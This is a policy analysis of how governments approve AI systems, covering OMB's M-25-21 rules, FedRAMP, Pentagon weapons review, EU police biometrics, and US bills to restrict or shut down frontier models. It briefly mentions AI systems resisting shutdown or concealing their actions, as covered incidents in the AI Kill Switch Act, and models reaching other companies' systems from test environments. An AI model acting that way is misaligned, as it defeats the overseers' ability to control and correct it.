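A short legal deadline did not guarantee a short review. Nvidia said licensing of its chips took more than half a year, about twice the 90 days in Clinton's order. The cable partners needed 18 months, and U.S. Steel's new owners waited about as long between announcing the deal and getting approval. In each case, the government wanted changes and the companies had reason to keep negotiating. Deadlines probably matter more in easy cases, where the main risk is that a busy office leaves the file unread.

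Reviews are more likely to stay short if most cases never reach the slowest stage. The nuclear tiers and the FAA's approvals for classes of payloads work this way. CFIUS also offers a short form that gets a response within 30 days, though it may respond by asking for a full notice. Treating an agency's silence as consent saves time too, but it can let a case through without review.

The largest changes came where officials could withhold something valuable and bargain over conditions. Nippon Steel accepted terms it would not have chosen in order to get clearance, and Google and Facebook did the same to use a cable they had already paid for. These cases attracted unusual attention, and many of the 233 CFIUS notices in 2023 went through without conditions. Such examples don't show how often a better result came from a second agency's evidence rather than the government's bargaining power.

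Someone also has to check that companies follow the conditions. In 2020, a Senate investigation found that Team Telecom had rarely inspected Chinese phone companies that had promised to follow security terms. According to Meeks, Teter told Congress that he was not aware of any post-delivery checks by Nvidia on the H200s it had shipped to China. Without inspections, the departments that licensed those exports have little way of knowing where the chips are now.

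## Outside approval of the government's own high-risk AI

A US civilian agency usually needs only its own approval to use a high-risk AI system, though it must test the system and document the risks. Private exporters and rocket companies, by contrast, need the government's permission to export or launch. In the European Union, police need approval from a judge or an independent authority for some uses of face recognition, and must consult a data protection authority about other risky projects.

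### How a civilian agency approves its own system

The American rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. OMB's 2025 memo *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) covers "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to benefits, health, safety or critical infrastructure. The memo lists 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, the identification of criminal suspects and decisions about asylum.

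Suppose a benefits agency wants software that flags claims as possible fraud, a use that is on the list. The agency must first test the software under conditions close to real use. If the vendor won't reveal how the model works, the agency can send the model sample claims and study the answers. The agency then writes an impact assessment that covers the purpose, the data, the expected savings and the effects on people's privacy and civil rights.

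A colleague who had no part in developing the system reviews the assessment and notes any gaps. The comments go to the official who will accept the risk, and that official can sign despite them. OMB encourages agencies to choose an official who is accountable for the program's results, and this may well be the person who wanted the software. After deployment, the agency has to monitor the system, train its operators and, where appropriate, give people a human review and a chance to appeal.

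The colleague's comments resemble a reviewing agency's opinion, but the colleague works for the same agency head. Large agencies also have an AI governance board that includes privacy, civil rights and legal staff, and a deputy secretary of the same department chairs it.

#### Waivers and what OMB sees

Each agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power and must confirm each waiver every year. Small, temporary pilots are exempt from the requirements if the officer certifies them.

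The same officer has to promote AI within the agency. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates" and promises no new layers of approval. If the agency head judges the officer by how much AI the agency adopts, even a careful and honest officer has a reason to grant waivers.

The agency reports each waiver to OMB within 30 days after the officer grants it, with the justification and evidence. OMB also receives most agencies' yearly inventories of AI uses and can ask why an agency decided that a listed use was not high-impact. The agency must publish a summary of each such decision and each waiver. The memo does not require OMB to approve these decisions or waivers beforehand, so at most OMB can object after the system is running.

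OMB memo M-25-21 does not cover AI in national security systems, and it exempts intelligence agencies from its testing and assessment rules. Edwards's *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (2026) reports that those uses fall under National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which replaced a Biden-era memorandum. M-25-21 still applied to civilian agencies in 2026. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) added contract terms for language models but no requirement for outside approval.

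### What agencies reported at the 2026 deadline

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to meet the requirements for high-impact uses or stop those uses. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done.

The Department of Veterans Affairs, which had the most to report, filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 high-impact systems in use, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four others or moved them back to development. This is some evidence that a deadline can make an agency withdraw systems without an order from outside, though it is unclear whether the four had failed a test or only lacked paperwork.

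Results at other agencies were weaker. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the independent review as unfinished. EPA was using one high-impact system that did not yet meet every requirement. Read strictly, M-25-21 required EPA to stop using the system until it did. HHS and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation and Commerce had neither published updated inventories nor answered FedScoop. Commerce and HHS would be obvious candidates to review other agencies' AI.

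FedScoop found few waivers. One was for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Energy Department's chief AI officer had waived the independent review, the only step that brings in someone else's judgment. The department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so the tool apparently did not need the waiver.

The agencies reported these figures themselves. A filled-in field shows only that an official wrote an answer, and the test it describes may have been poor. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that waivers could become more common as agencies refine their approach.

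#### Leaving the high-impact category

An agency has little need for a waiver if it can decide that a system is not high-impact and therefore exempt from the rules. By April, the Energy Department had reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact, and EPA had done the same with a records system. No outside agency had to confirm these decisions. They may well have been sensible corrections, since an office assistant that drafts emails is rarely used to decide who receives benefits.

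The difficult part of the definition is "principal basis". In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring rules, tried to explain the term. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, AI may summarize applications without being high-impact if the deciding official independently reads the underlying record and bases the decision on it. If the official merely approves the AI's output, the use is high-impact.

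The same résumé software can therefore count as high-risk or not, depending on how carefully a manager reads the applications. A manager may well open every file when there are 20 applicants but is far less likely to when there are 2,000, and an inventory entry written months earlier would not show that change. OPM also has an interest in how such software is classified, because it is adding AI features to the hiring tools it offers other agencies.

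FedScoop found that agencies had already applied the definition differently in their 2025 compliance plans. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, attributes part of the difficulty to an approach that leaves more to each agency's discretion. *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* (Collins, 2026) reports that OMB's instructions fully addressed two of the ten privacy challenges Congress's auditors examined. Among other things, OMB had not clearly explained how to audit systems that process sensitive information.

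### One security review for many agencies

The government already has an alternative to making every agency check everything itself. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews the security of cloud services that agencies want to buy. The General Services Administration, the government's purchasing and property agency, runs it.

An independent assessor tests the service's security controls. Once the service has a FedRAMP authorization, a 2022 law requires other agencies to presume the assessment is adequate. An official at each agency must still authorize the service for use there, and can ask for more if the agency has a demonstrable need. Traditionally, a company had to find an agency willing to sponsor its first authorization. A faster route that began in 2025 lets some companies apply without a sponsor.

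Reusing one assessment saves a lot of work. If ten agencies each took six months to assess the same service, they would use five years of staff time in total. But if all ten rely on one assessment, any flaw the assessor missed affects all of them.

FedRAMP also assesses only security. It can establish that a company encrypts its data and controls who can access it, but not whether a model reads an X-ray correctly. The same chatbot may be harmless for drafting meeting notes but dangerous for deciding asylum claims. To copy the program for frontier models, the government could have CAISI examine each model's general capabilities once, but each agency would still have to test its own planned use.

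### Senior review of autonomous weapons

The Defense Department has a stricter procedure for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once switched on. Its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires senior officials to approve certain weapons twice, in addition to the usual weapons reviews. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists the officials who must sign.

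| Official | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Under Secretary for Policy | Yes | Yes |
| Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Yes | Yes |
| Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Yes | No |
| Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment | No | Yes |

These offices all belong to one department and answer to the Secretary of Defense, so none of them can block a weapon for long if the secretary wants it. They do have different knowledge, though. A policy official may notice that an ally would object to a weapon, and an engineer may notice that it fails in fog. The first approval comes before the military has spent most of the money, when changing the design is still cheap.

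The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The entry for *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI laws, records a provision on notifying Congress about these waivers. Notice lets members ask questions, but it does not give them or another department a vote on the waiver.

There is little public evidence that the review has stopped anything. Around the time of the 2023 revision, Breaking Defense quoted a statement implying that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Either no program had combined enough autonomy with the power to kill to require the review, or officials had waived it for those that did. Later Pentagon statements were more ambiguous. Developers may also have kept a human in control partly to avoid the review.

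The definition of an autonomous weapon therefore matters as much as the signatures. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes persistent disagreement about what the term means. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the department should treat the whole chain of software from sensor to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Under the present definition, a frontier model that recommends targets to an officer would probably not require senior review, because the officer formally chooses. But the officer may not have time to question the recommendation, much like the manager with 2,000 résumés.

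In June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat. Gallego warned the department against shortening tests or reducing human judgment over the use of force. The 90 days ended on September 3, and the department does not appear to have published a new version.

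A memo on counter-drone weapons suggests how the department might speed up its reviews. On September 28, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the military services to finish legal reviews of these weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. They may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless something important has changed. Executive Gov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. If an office doesn't answer within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's staff.

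Under that last rule, silence counts as neither consent nor refusal, and the matter goes to a more senior official. This works because everyone involved has the same boss. When two departments are involved, only the White House could fill that role, and it has less time to deal with overdue files.

### When European police need permission

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, generally bans police from using live remote biometric identification in public places. This mostly means cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Article 5 allows exceptions for finding certain victims and missing people, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in serious crimes. The exceptions apply only in countries that have put them into national law.

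Suppose police want to use real-time facial recognition to search a railway station for an abducted child. Under Article 5(3) of the EU AI Act, they must first get authorization from a judge or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system. The judge or authority may approve the search only if it is necessary and proportionate, and must limit its duration, area and targets to what is strictly necessary.

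The Act sets no deadline for the judge's answer. In a justified emergency, police can start scanning as long as they ask for authorization within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. Police therefore can't decide alone even in an emergency, whereas an American chief AI officer can waive a requirement and need only report it to OMB.

Police will also need approval to search recorded footage for a particular suspect. They must get it beforehand or request it within 48 hours, except when they first try to identify a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the crime.

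#### Assessment before police can buy a system

Under Article 43, a high-risk biometric system must pass an assessment against the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality, before a company can sell it. If the company has fully applied official European standards, it can do this assessment itself. Otherwise it needs an outside assessor, normally a private testing firm that a government has approved.

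If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority must do the outside assessment. This must be a data protection authority or a body with similar independence. The Act sets no time limit for the assessment. A certificate lasts at most four years before renewal.

This protection covers less than it seems. A company that can assess itself avoids review by the public authority. Makers of most other high-risk police tools, such as software that predicts whether someone will reoffend, assess their own products in any case.

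In 2026, the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Omnibus, which postponed the duties on high-risk systems. Those duties, including Article 43 for biometrics and the rule on recorded footage, now apply from December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products, they apply from August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The Omnibus did not postpone the live scanning rules, which have applied since February 2, 2025. The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, so it has no counterpart to the Pentagon's weapons review.

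### Asking the data protection authority first

Many government AI projects use personal data, so they are already subject to an older duty under Article 36 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An organization must consult its national data protection authority before it starts processing data if its own assessment finds a high risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. The authority has eight weeks to give written advice, or 14 if the case is complex, and it can pause the deadline while it waits for information.

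Police follow a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive. Article 28 requires them to consult the data protection authority before setting up a new filing system if their assessment finds a high risk, or if the type of processing is itself risky, for instance because it uses new technology. The authority has six weeks to respond, plus a month for complex cases.

Both laws describe the authority's response as advice, but the authority can also order changes or ban the processing, so consultation in these cases is closer to a veto than the word suggests. If the authority does not respond, it has not approved the processing and can still intervene later.

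It is hard to establish how often organizations consult because each national authority keeps its own figures, and Europe has no regular count like the one for wildlife consultations. The GDPR's duty to consult probably arises rarely, since the organization that wants the project judges how much risk remains. It can avoid consulting by making an optimistic assessment, much as the Army Corps can avoid a consultation by deciding that a dock has no effect on salmon.

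#### Face recognition in Italy and Sweden

Italy provides the clearest case of an opinion that stopped a police system. Its interior ministry had bought face recognition software called SARI in two versions. In 2018 the data protection authority, the Garante, accepted the version that compared a single photograph with police records, because it automated a search that officers already did by hand.

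The other version, SARI Real Time, would have compared everyone who passed certain cameras with a watchlist of up to 10,000 faces. In March 2021, before the ministry switched it on, the Garante issued an unfavorable opinion. It found that no Italian law provided a sufficient basis for such processing. It also warned that the system would scan large numbers of people of no interest to the police, including people at political demonstrations.

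That December, Parliament suspended most face recognition in public places until the end of 2023, and later extended the suspension until the end of 2025. Police could still use the technology to prevent or investigate crime, but outside the work of judges and prosecutors they now needed a favorable opinion from the Garante, whose opinion had previously been only advisory.

The two opinions are good evidence that an outside authority can tell an acceptable system from an unacceptable one, even when the same ministry proposes both. But the second objection was mainly legal, so the Garante did not have to establish how often the software misidentified people, which is closer to what a reviewer of a frontier model would need to know. The ministry had also paid for the system before learning that it could not use it.

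Consultation can miss tools that staff use without approval, as happened in Sweden. In 2019, the Swedish data protection authority let police compare crime scene images with their register of offenders, but told them to decide first how long they would keep the biometric data. Meanwhile, some officers were using Clearview AI without their managers' approval. The American app searches billions of photos from the internet, and no one had asked the authority about it. The authority learned of its use later and fined the police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) in 2021.

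### What an outside signature adds

| Decision | Who must agree | Time allowed for the answer | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| US civilian agency uses high-impact AI | An official of the same agency | None set | The agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements |
| Pentagon fields an autonomous weapon | Three senior officials of the same department | None set | The Deputy Secretary can waive the review |
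| EU police scan faces live | A judge or independent authority | None set | Police can start and ask within 24 hours |
| EU police begin other high-risk processing | No one, but the data protection authority must be asked and can ban it | Six weeks, plus a month | No general exception |

Independence is the strongest argument for outside approval. An American reviewer who finds a gap in an impact assessment must tell a colleague, and perhaps a future boss, that the project isn't ready. The Garante could reject a ministry's plan without that pressure. The president could probably dismiss the head of a US agency with the same power, but could not dismiss a judge. Federal wiretap law already requires a judge's approval for interceptions, though in some emergencies officials can start first and apply within 48 hours. A judge could decide whether a search is proportionate, but would need technical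 help to assess whether a model is safe.

The agency using an AI system often has more relevant expertise than an outside reviewer. Doctors at Veterans Affairs know far more about colonoscopies than OMB's staff do, and they can watch how colleagues use the software. An outside reviewer is more useful for testing what the agency cannot, such as whether someone can trick the underlying model into revealing patient records.

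Self-approval should be faster, because agencies don't have to send anything to an outside reviewer. Yet several agencies missed the one-year deadline for meeting M-25-21's requirements, even though they already knew most of them from the Biden administration's version. Outside approval of every use would be much slower. If one team spent six weeks on each of the 90 systems at Veterans Affairs, it would need more than ten years.

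OMB could instead require outside agreement only when an agency wants to waive a requirement or remove a use from the presumed list. In both cases the agency is exempting itself and must already give its reasons in writing. The few waivers published in April suggest that reviewers would have little to do at first. The number of reclassifications is less certain and could rise quickly if more agencies adopt OPM's reading of "principal basis".

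## Laws and bills on clearing private frontier models

OMB can set conditions on the AI that federal agencies use, but only Congress can require private developers in general to clear a release with the government. Several members have written bills on the subject. Most would give the decision to one department, and few specify what any other agency should contribute.

The pending bills will lapse if the current Congress does not enact them before it ends on January 3, 2027. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, where Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and a 56–44 Senate majority, according to Lau and colleagues. President Trump could still veto any bill that Congress passes.

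### Commerce's emergency order in the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists Lori Trahan among the bill's five original cosponsors. Developers would have to publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks by the time they deploy it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). They would not need anyone's approval before a release.

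Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

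Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on March 1. The developer has until March 11 to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. The provisional order expires after 45 days, on April 15, so the Secretary must replace it with a final order by then to continue the restriction. A final order that takes effect on April 15 lasts 90 days, until July 14, and the Secretary can renew it only on a new finding.

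The developer could then challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Before the final order, a court could review the provisional order only on a claim that the law or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. The 2026 controls on Fable lasted 18 days, so Commerce could impose and lift similar controls before a court could review the evidence for them.

The only official the Secretary must consult before acting is the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official whom the Secretary appoints. The Secretary does not need the Under Secretary's concurrence. Section 8 gives the NSA, CISA, Energy and HHS no role. The Under Secretary would also have to write three sets of rules within 180 days, license outside verifiers and handle incident reports. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects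 that the bill does little to set up the office that would do this work.

Commerce would get its outside evidence from private firms. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier. If the verifier decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. Verifiers would have some reason to report problems, because the Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's license if models it verified proved inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. But a verifier without security clearances could not check a model against the NSA's classified evidence.

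The exclusivity clause may be the most important limit. It would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other action taken on that ground. The clause would rule out a letter like the one Anthropic received in June if Commerce based it on such a risk. But if Commerce based the letter on a lesser danger, such as foreign access to useful hacking tools, the clause might not apply.

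An order under section 8 would have given Anthropic more information than the June letter did. It would have had to describe the danger with "reasonable particularity", state what would end the restriction and list any changes that could make the model safe. The Secretary could also have limited the order to particular users, which would have let the NSA keep Mythos. But Commerce would not have had to ask the NSA whether it was using the model.

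By November, Trahan was reworking the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. The new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also require more reporting of safety incidents, as well as disclosures and audits when a company uses AI to build new models with little human involvement. None of the reported changes would add a second agency to the emergency order.

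### Homeland Security's shutdown order

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a competing bill on the same day. Their *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system. The Secretary must first determine, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred.

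This is interagency consultation, since the three officials run separate organizations. But the bill does not require the consulted officials to answer in writing or by a deadline, and it lets the Secretary disregard their answers.

The developer has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider a shutdown order, which stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is denied. The developer can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days. Unlike an order under the FRONTIER Act, a shutdown order has no expiry date.

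An order could come only after a covered incident. These incidents include unintended conduct by a system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage, and a system resisting shutdown or concealing what it is doing. Jassy's warning about Fable would probably not have qualified, because it concerned people getting around safeguards and no one had reported serious harm.

The bill also excludes incidents during red-teaming, in which testers attack a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws. Anthropic's four reported intrusions began in test environments but reached other companies' systems. A developer could argue that such an intrusion was part of a test, and CISA could argue that the environment was no longer controlled. A drafter could avoid this dispute by ending the exclusion as soon as a system reaches beyond the test environment.

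### Proposals for testing before release

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Blumenthal, would make testing a condition of deployment. It covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in the FRONTIER Act. Developers would have to join the Energy Department's testing program and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. Those that deployed a model without complying would face penalties of at least $1 million a day.

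The Department of Energy would give the developer a report on the risks it found, but the bill doesn't authorize the department to refuse a release because of them. The bill also sets no deadline for testing. A developer that has joined the program and answered every request could apparently deploy before the tests end, though the department might delay a release by repeatedly asking for more material. The bill gives no other agency a part in the testing and provides no appeal.

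An earlier Senate bill went furthest in bringing other agencies into the review. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and four colleagues from both parties introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* in December 2024, two weeks before the Congress ended. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in Commerce to review models before deployment. *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, from Sen. Angus King's office, compared these evaluations to the ones CFIUS conducts for foreign investment. AGORA, which lists the bill as defunct, summarizes it as prohibiting the deployment of risky models.

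The new office would have worked "in coordination with" eight named bodies, including the NSA, CISA, Energy and HHS. The eight come from only five departments, one of which is Commerce itself. Each body would have had to lend the office at least one employee for at least a year. An HHS biologist on loan could have spotted a danger that Commerce's staff missed, without a separate exchange of letters between departments. But the biologist would have worked under a Commerce official, and the section on coordination gave no way to resolve a disagreement with HHS.

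In September 2026, three senators were negotiating a broader bill that would let the government block the release of models it considered unsafe. They were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that companies could challenge a decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would get and disagreed about who would run the tests. They published no text, and senators left for the election recess without advancing a comprehensive package.

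Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, proposed her own framework on October 7. According to MeriTalk, NIST would write safety standards, government and independent experts would test models continuously, and independent auditors would check that a developer meets the standards before it releases a covered model. MeriTalk does not report whether any agency could overrule the auditors. Cantwell chaired the committee until 2025, so her framework may matter more once Democrats control the Senate.

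The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would stop advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. A summary from Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, mentions a board of expert advisers but no other agency that must agree. The summary gives no date by which the new agency must be ready, so the pause could last for years if Congress delays the agency's funding or the president delays appointments to it.

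### What the bills leave unsettled

Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced in November, gives the NSA a larger role than the other proposals do. The table compares it with those still under consideration that month.

| Proposal | Who decides | Who else must be asked or agree | Time allowed | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce | A Commerce official must be asked | 45 days for a provisional order, then 90, renewable | Federal courts, once the order is final |
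| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, through CISA | Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence must be asked | No limit on the order, five days to answer a petition | A federal appeals court |
| American AI Security Act | Commerce writes the rules and the NSA examines models | Commerce coordinates the rules with Defense and the NSA | If time runs out, the developer may release | Not reported |
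| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy runs the tests but cannot fail a model | No other agency | None set | No appeal provided |
| Senate draft | Not settled | Not settled | Not reported | Federal courts |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new agency | No other agency in the summary | No end date for the pause | Not stated in the summary |
| Cantwell framework | NIST sets standards and auditors check them | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

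If a bill names only one agency, others could still advise it, and the president could order them to. But the agency in charge would have no legal duty to consult them, and Congress would have no written answer from them to read. Only the two bills that name a second agency come close to interagency review, and neither requires that agency's agreement to a decision on a particular model.

The bills also conflict, because the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause excludes powers in other laws unless those laws expressly refer to it, and the AI Kill Switch Act does not. If Congress passed both as introduced, Homeland Security might be able to shut down a model over a smaller danger but not over an imminent catastrophic one. Courts might resolve the conflict differently, but adding one cross-reference would avoid it.

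### China's review of public services

China already requires companies to get clearance before opening many generative AI services to the public. Under its 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people needs a security assessment, and its provider must file the algorithm with the authorities. The rules exempt systems that are not offered to the public in mainland China, including those a company uses only internally.

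The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads the process. A developer normally applies to the CAC's provincial office, which checks the application before officials in Beijing decide. Six other bodies issued the measures with the CAC, including the ministries for industry, science, education and public security. They supervise AI within their own fields, but the measures don't require each of them to approve a service.

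The rules fix only part of the waiting time. Separate rules from 2022 give officials 30 working days to process an algorithm filing once they have complete documents, but the 2023 measures set no deadline for the security assessment. In July 2024, the Financial Times quoted an employee of one AI company who said that the company had failed its first attempt without a clear explanation and that the whole process had taken months. Many companies were still able to launch services, as the regulator reported that 302 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024.

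Much of China's testing concerns what a chatbot says. Under a technical standard issued in 2024, a model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Officials can check this with a list of questions, but finding out whether a model can break into a well-defended network takes far longer. China's record is therefore weak evidence of how long an American safety review would take.

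### A power to block, with limits

Like Anthropic, the Center for American Progress wants a statutory power to block unsafe releases. Its proposal would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. It wants these limits to apply whichever law the government uses, and to cover open-weight models too.

The strongest objection is that a clear legal power could make political abuse easier. The think tank itself imagines a president who blocks one company's model but clears one from a rival in which his family has invested. A court might take months to discover the motive, and judges tend to defer to the government on national security. A developer could lose its lead during a restriction of even 45 days.

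However, the executive branch already used export controls in June without publishing a finding or holding a hearing. A new power would improve on this only if Congress also barred this use of export controls, as the FRONTIER Act partly does. Requiring the NSA's written opinion would also make a false technical justification harder to defend, though it would not stop a president who controls both agencies.

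A congressional override is hard to design. In INS v. Chadha (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't undo an executive decision by a vote of one chamber. Both chambers have to pass a measure and present it to the president, who would probably veto a bill that reversed his own order. Congress could instead make each restriction expire after a fixed period unless a new law extends it. That would protect developers better, but a dangerous model might become available again because Congress was in recess.

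### The case against preapproval

Opponents of licensing doubt that the government knows what it would be approving. The Foundation for American Innovation complained in June that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know which safety standards would make officials comfortable with a broad release. A statute could require published criteria, but scientists have not yet devised a reliable safety test, so officials might refuse safe models because no one could prove them safe.

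Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, has proposed private oversight instead. The government would license private governance bodies, and developers that chose to join one would get some protection from lawsuits. These bodies could hire experts and revise their standards faster than a government department can. But they would compete for the developers they oversee, so a lenient body might attract the most members.

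David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, has emphasized the race with China and warned about regulatory capture, in which large companies shape rules that burden their smaller rivals. In 2025 he accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. The warning deserves attention because months of testing would burden a startup more than an established developer. Congress could limit the burden by requiring review only for models with specific dangerous capabilities. It could also reduce delay by letting the reviewing agency test a model while the developer is still finishing it.

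Chinese companies also need clearance for public services, which weakens the argument about China. Still, a six-month American review could do much more damage than a two-month Chinese one. Preapproval is easiest to defend for open weights, because no one can recall them. For a hosted model, the power to restrict it quickly after release may prevent much of the same harm without delaying every safe model, provided that someone notices the danger in time.

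### A single new agency

The simplest alternative to consultation is to put all the experts in one agency. Sanders and Casar would do this, and Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat, has proposed an independent AI safety agency, according to Crowell & Moring. One agency could give developers one set of questions and one deadline, and it could not blame another department if it approved a dangerous model.

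A new agency could also avoid a conflict of interest at Commerce, which both promotes and restricts American technology. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it promoted and regulated nuclear power, so Congress split it in 1974 and gave the regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But an agency with only a safety mission would probably object too often, for the same reasons a security agency would.

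Defenders of consultation can reply that a new agency would still need evidence from other agencies, because the NSA would keep its classified knowledge of foreign hackers and HHS would keep its experts on disease outbreaks. If the new agency hired away their best staff, both would lose people they need for other work. The new agency's staff might also come to share a blind spot, as NASA's did.

Another difficulty is that a new agency takes time to set up. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in July 2010, took a year to open even though it inherited staff and powers from existing regulators. The Sanders–Casar plan would stop advanced development until a new AI agency was ready. Supporters consider that delay a benefit because they believe developers are already losing control of their systems. For anyone who disagrees, a better first step might be to give CAISI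 a statutory mission and require the NSA to answer its questions, then create a separate agency if that fails.

### Free speech and prior approval

A law that requires approval before someone publishes is a prior restraint, which American courts view with great suspicion. Courts have not settled whether a frontier model counts as speech. Federal appeals courts have held that the First Amendment protects computer code because programmers use it to communicate. But in Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), one of those courts upheld a ban on sharing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did rather than any message.

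In Bernstein v. Department of Justice (1999), an appeals panel ruled that the government could not require a mathematician to get an export license before publishing his encryption code. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the ruling never became binding precedent.

A developer would probably have its strongest free-speech claim when it publishes open weights, because that is most like publishing code. The government could answer that weights are billions of numbers that no one reads for their message, and that its aim is to prevent hacking or epidemics. A hosted model is more like a commercial service, although the developer or its users could still claim that the model's answers are speech. The legal risk may therefore be greatest for open-weight releases, where review before publication is most useful.

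The procedure a drafter writes may matter as much as the answer to that question. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), a Baltimore theater owner challenged a law that required a state board's approval for every film. The Supreme Court held that such a board must act within a short, fixed period, and that to stop a film it must go to court and prove its case. The court must then decide promptly.

A later case, Thomas v. Chicago Park District (2002), allows looser procedures when a permit does not depend on what someone wants to say. The rules must still contain standards clear enough to guide officials and let a court review their decisions. A law under which approval depended only on whether a model can break into a defined type of network would have a good chance of meeting this test, while a law that let an agency refuse a model for giving "harmful" political answers would almost certainly fail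 it.

These cases show that requiring concurrence without a deadline is risky. If the NSA could block a release by never replying, a developer would have no decision to challenge. Letting the developer release the model after a short deadline would largely solve that problem, but could let an unexamined model through. The law could instead require the government to ask a judge for more time, which would protect the public better if a test revealed a possible danger on the last day.

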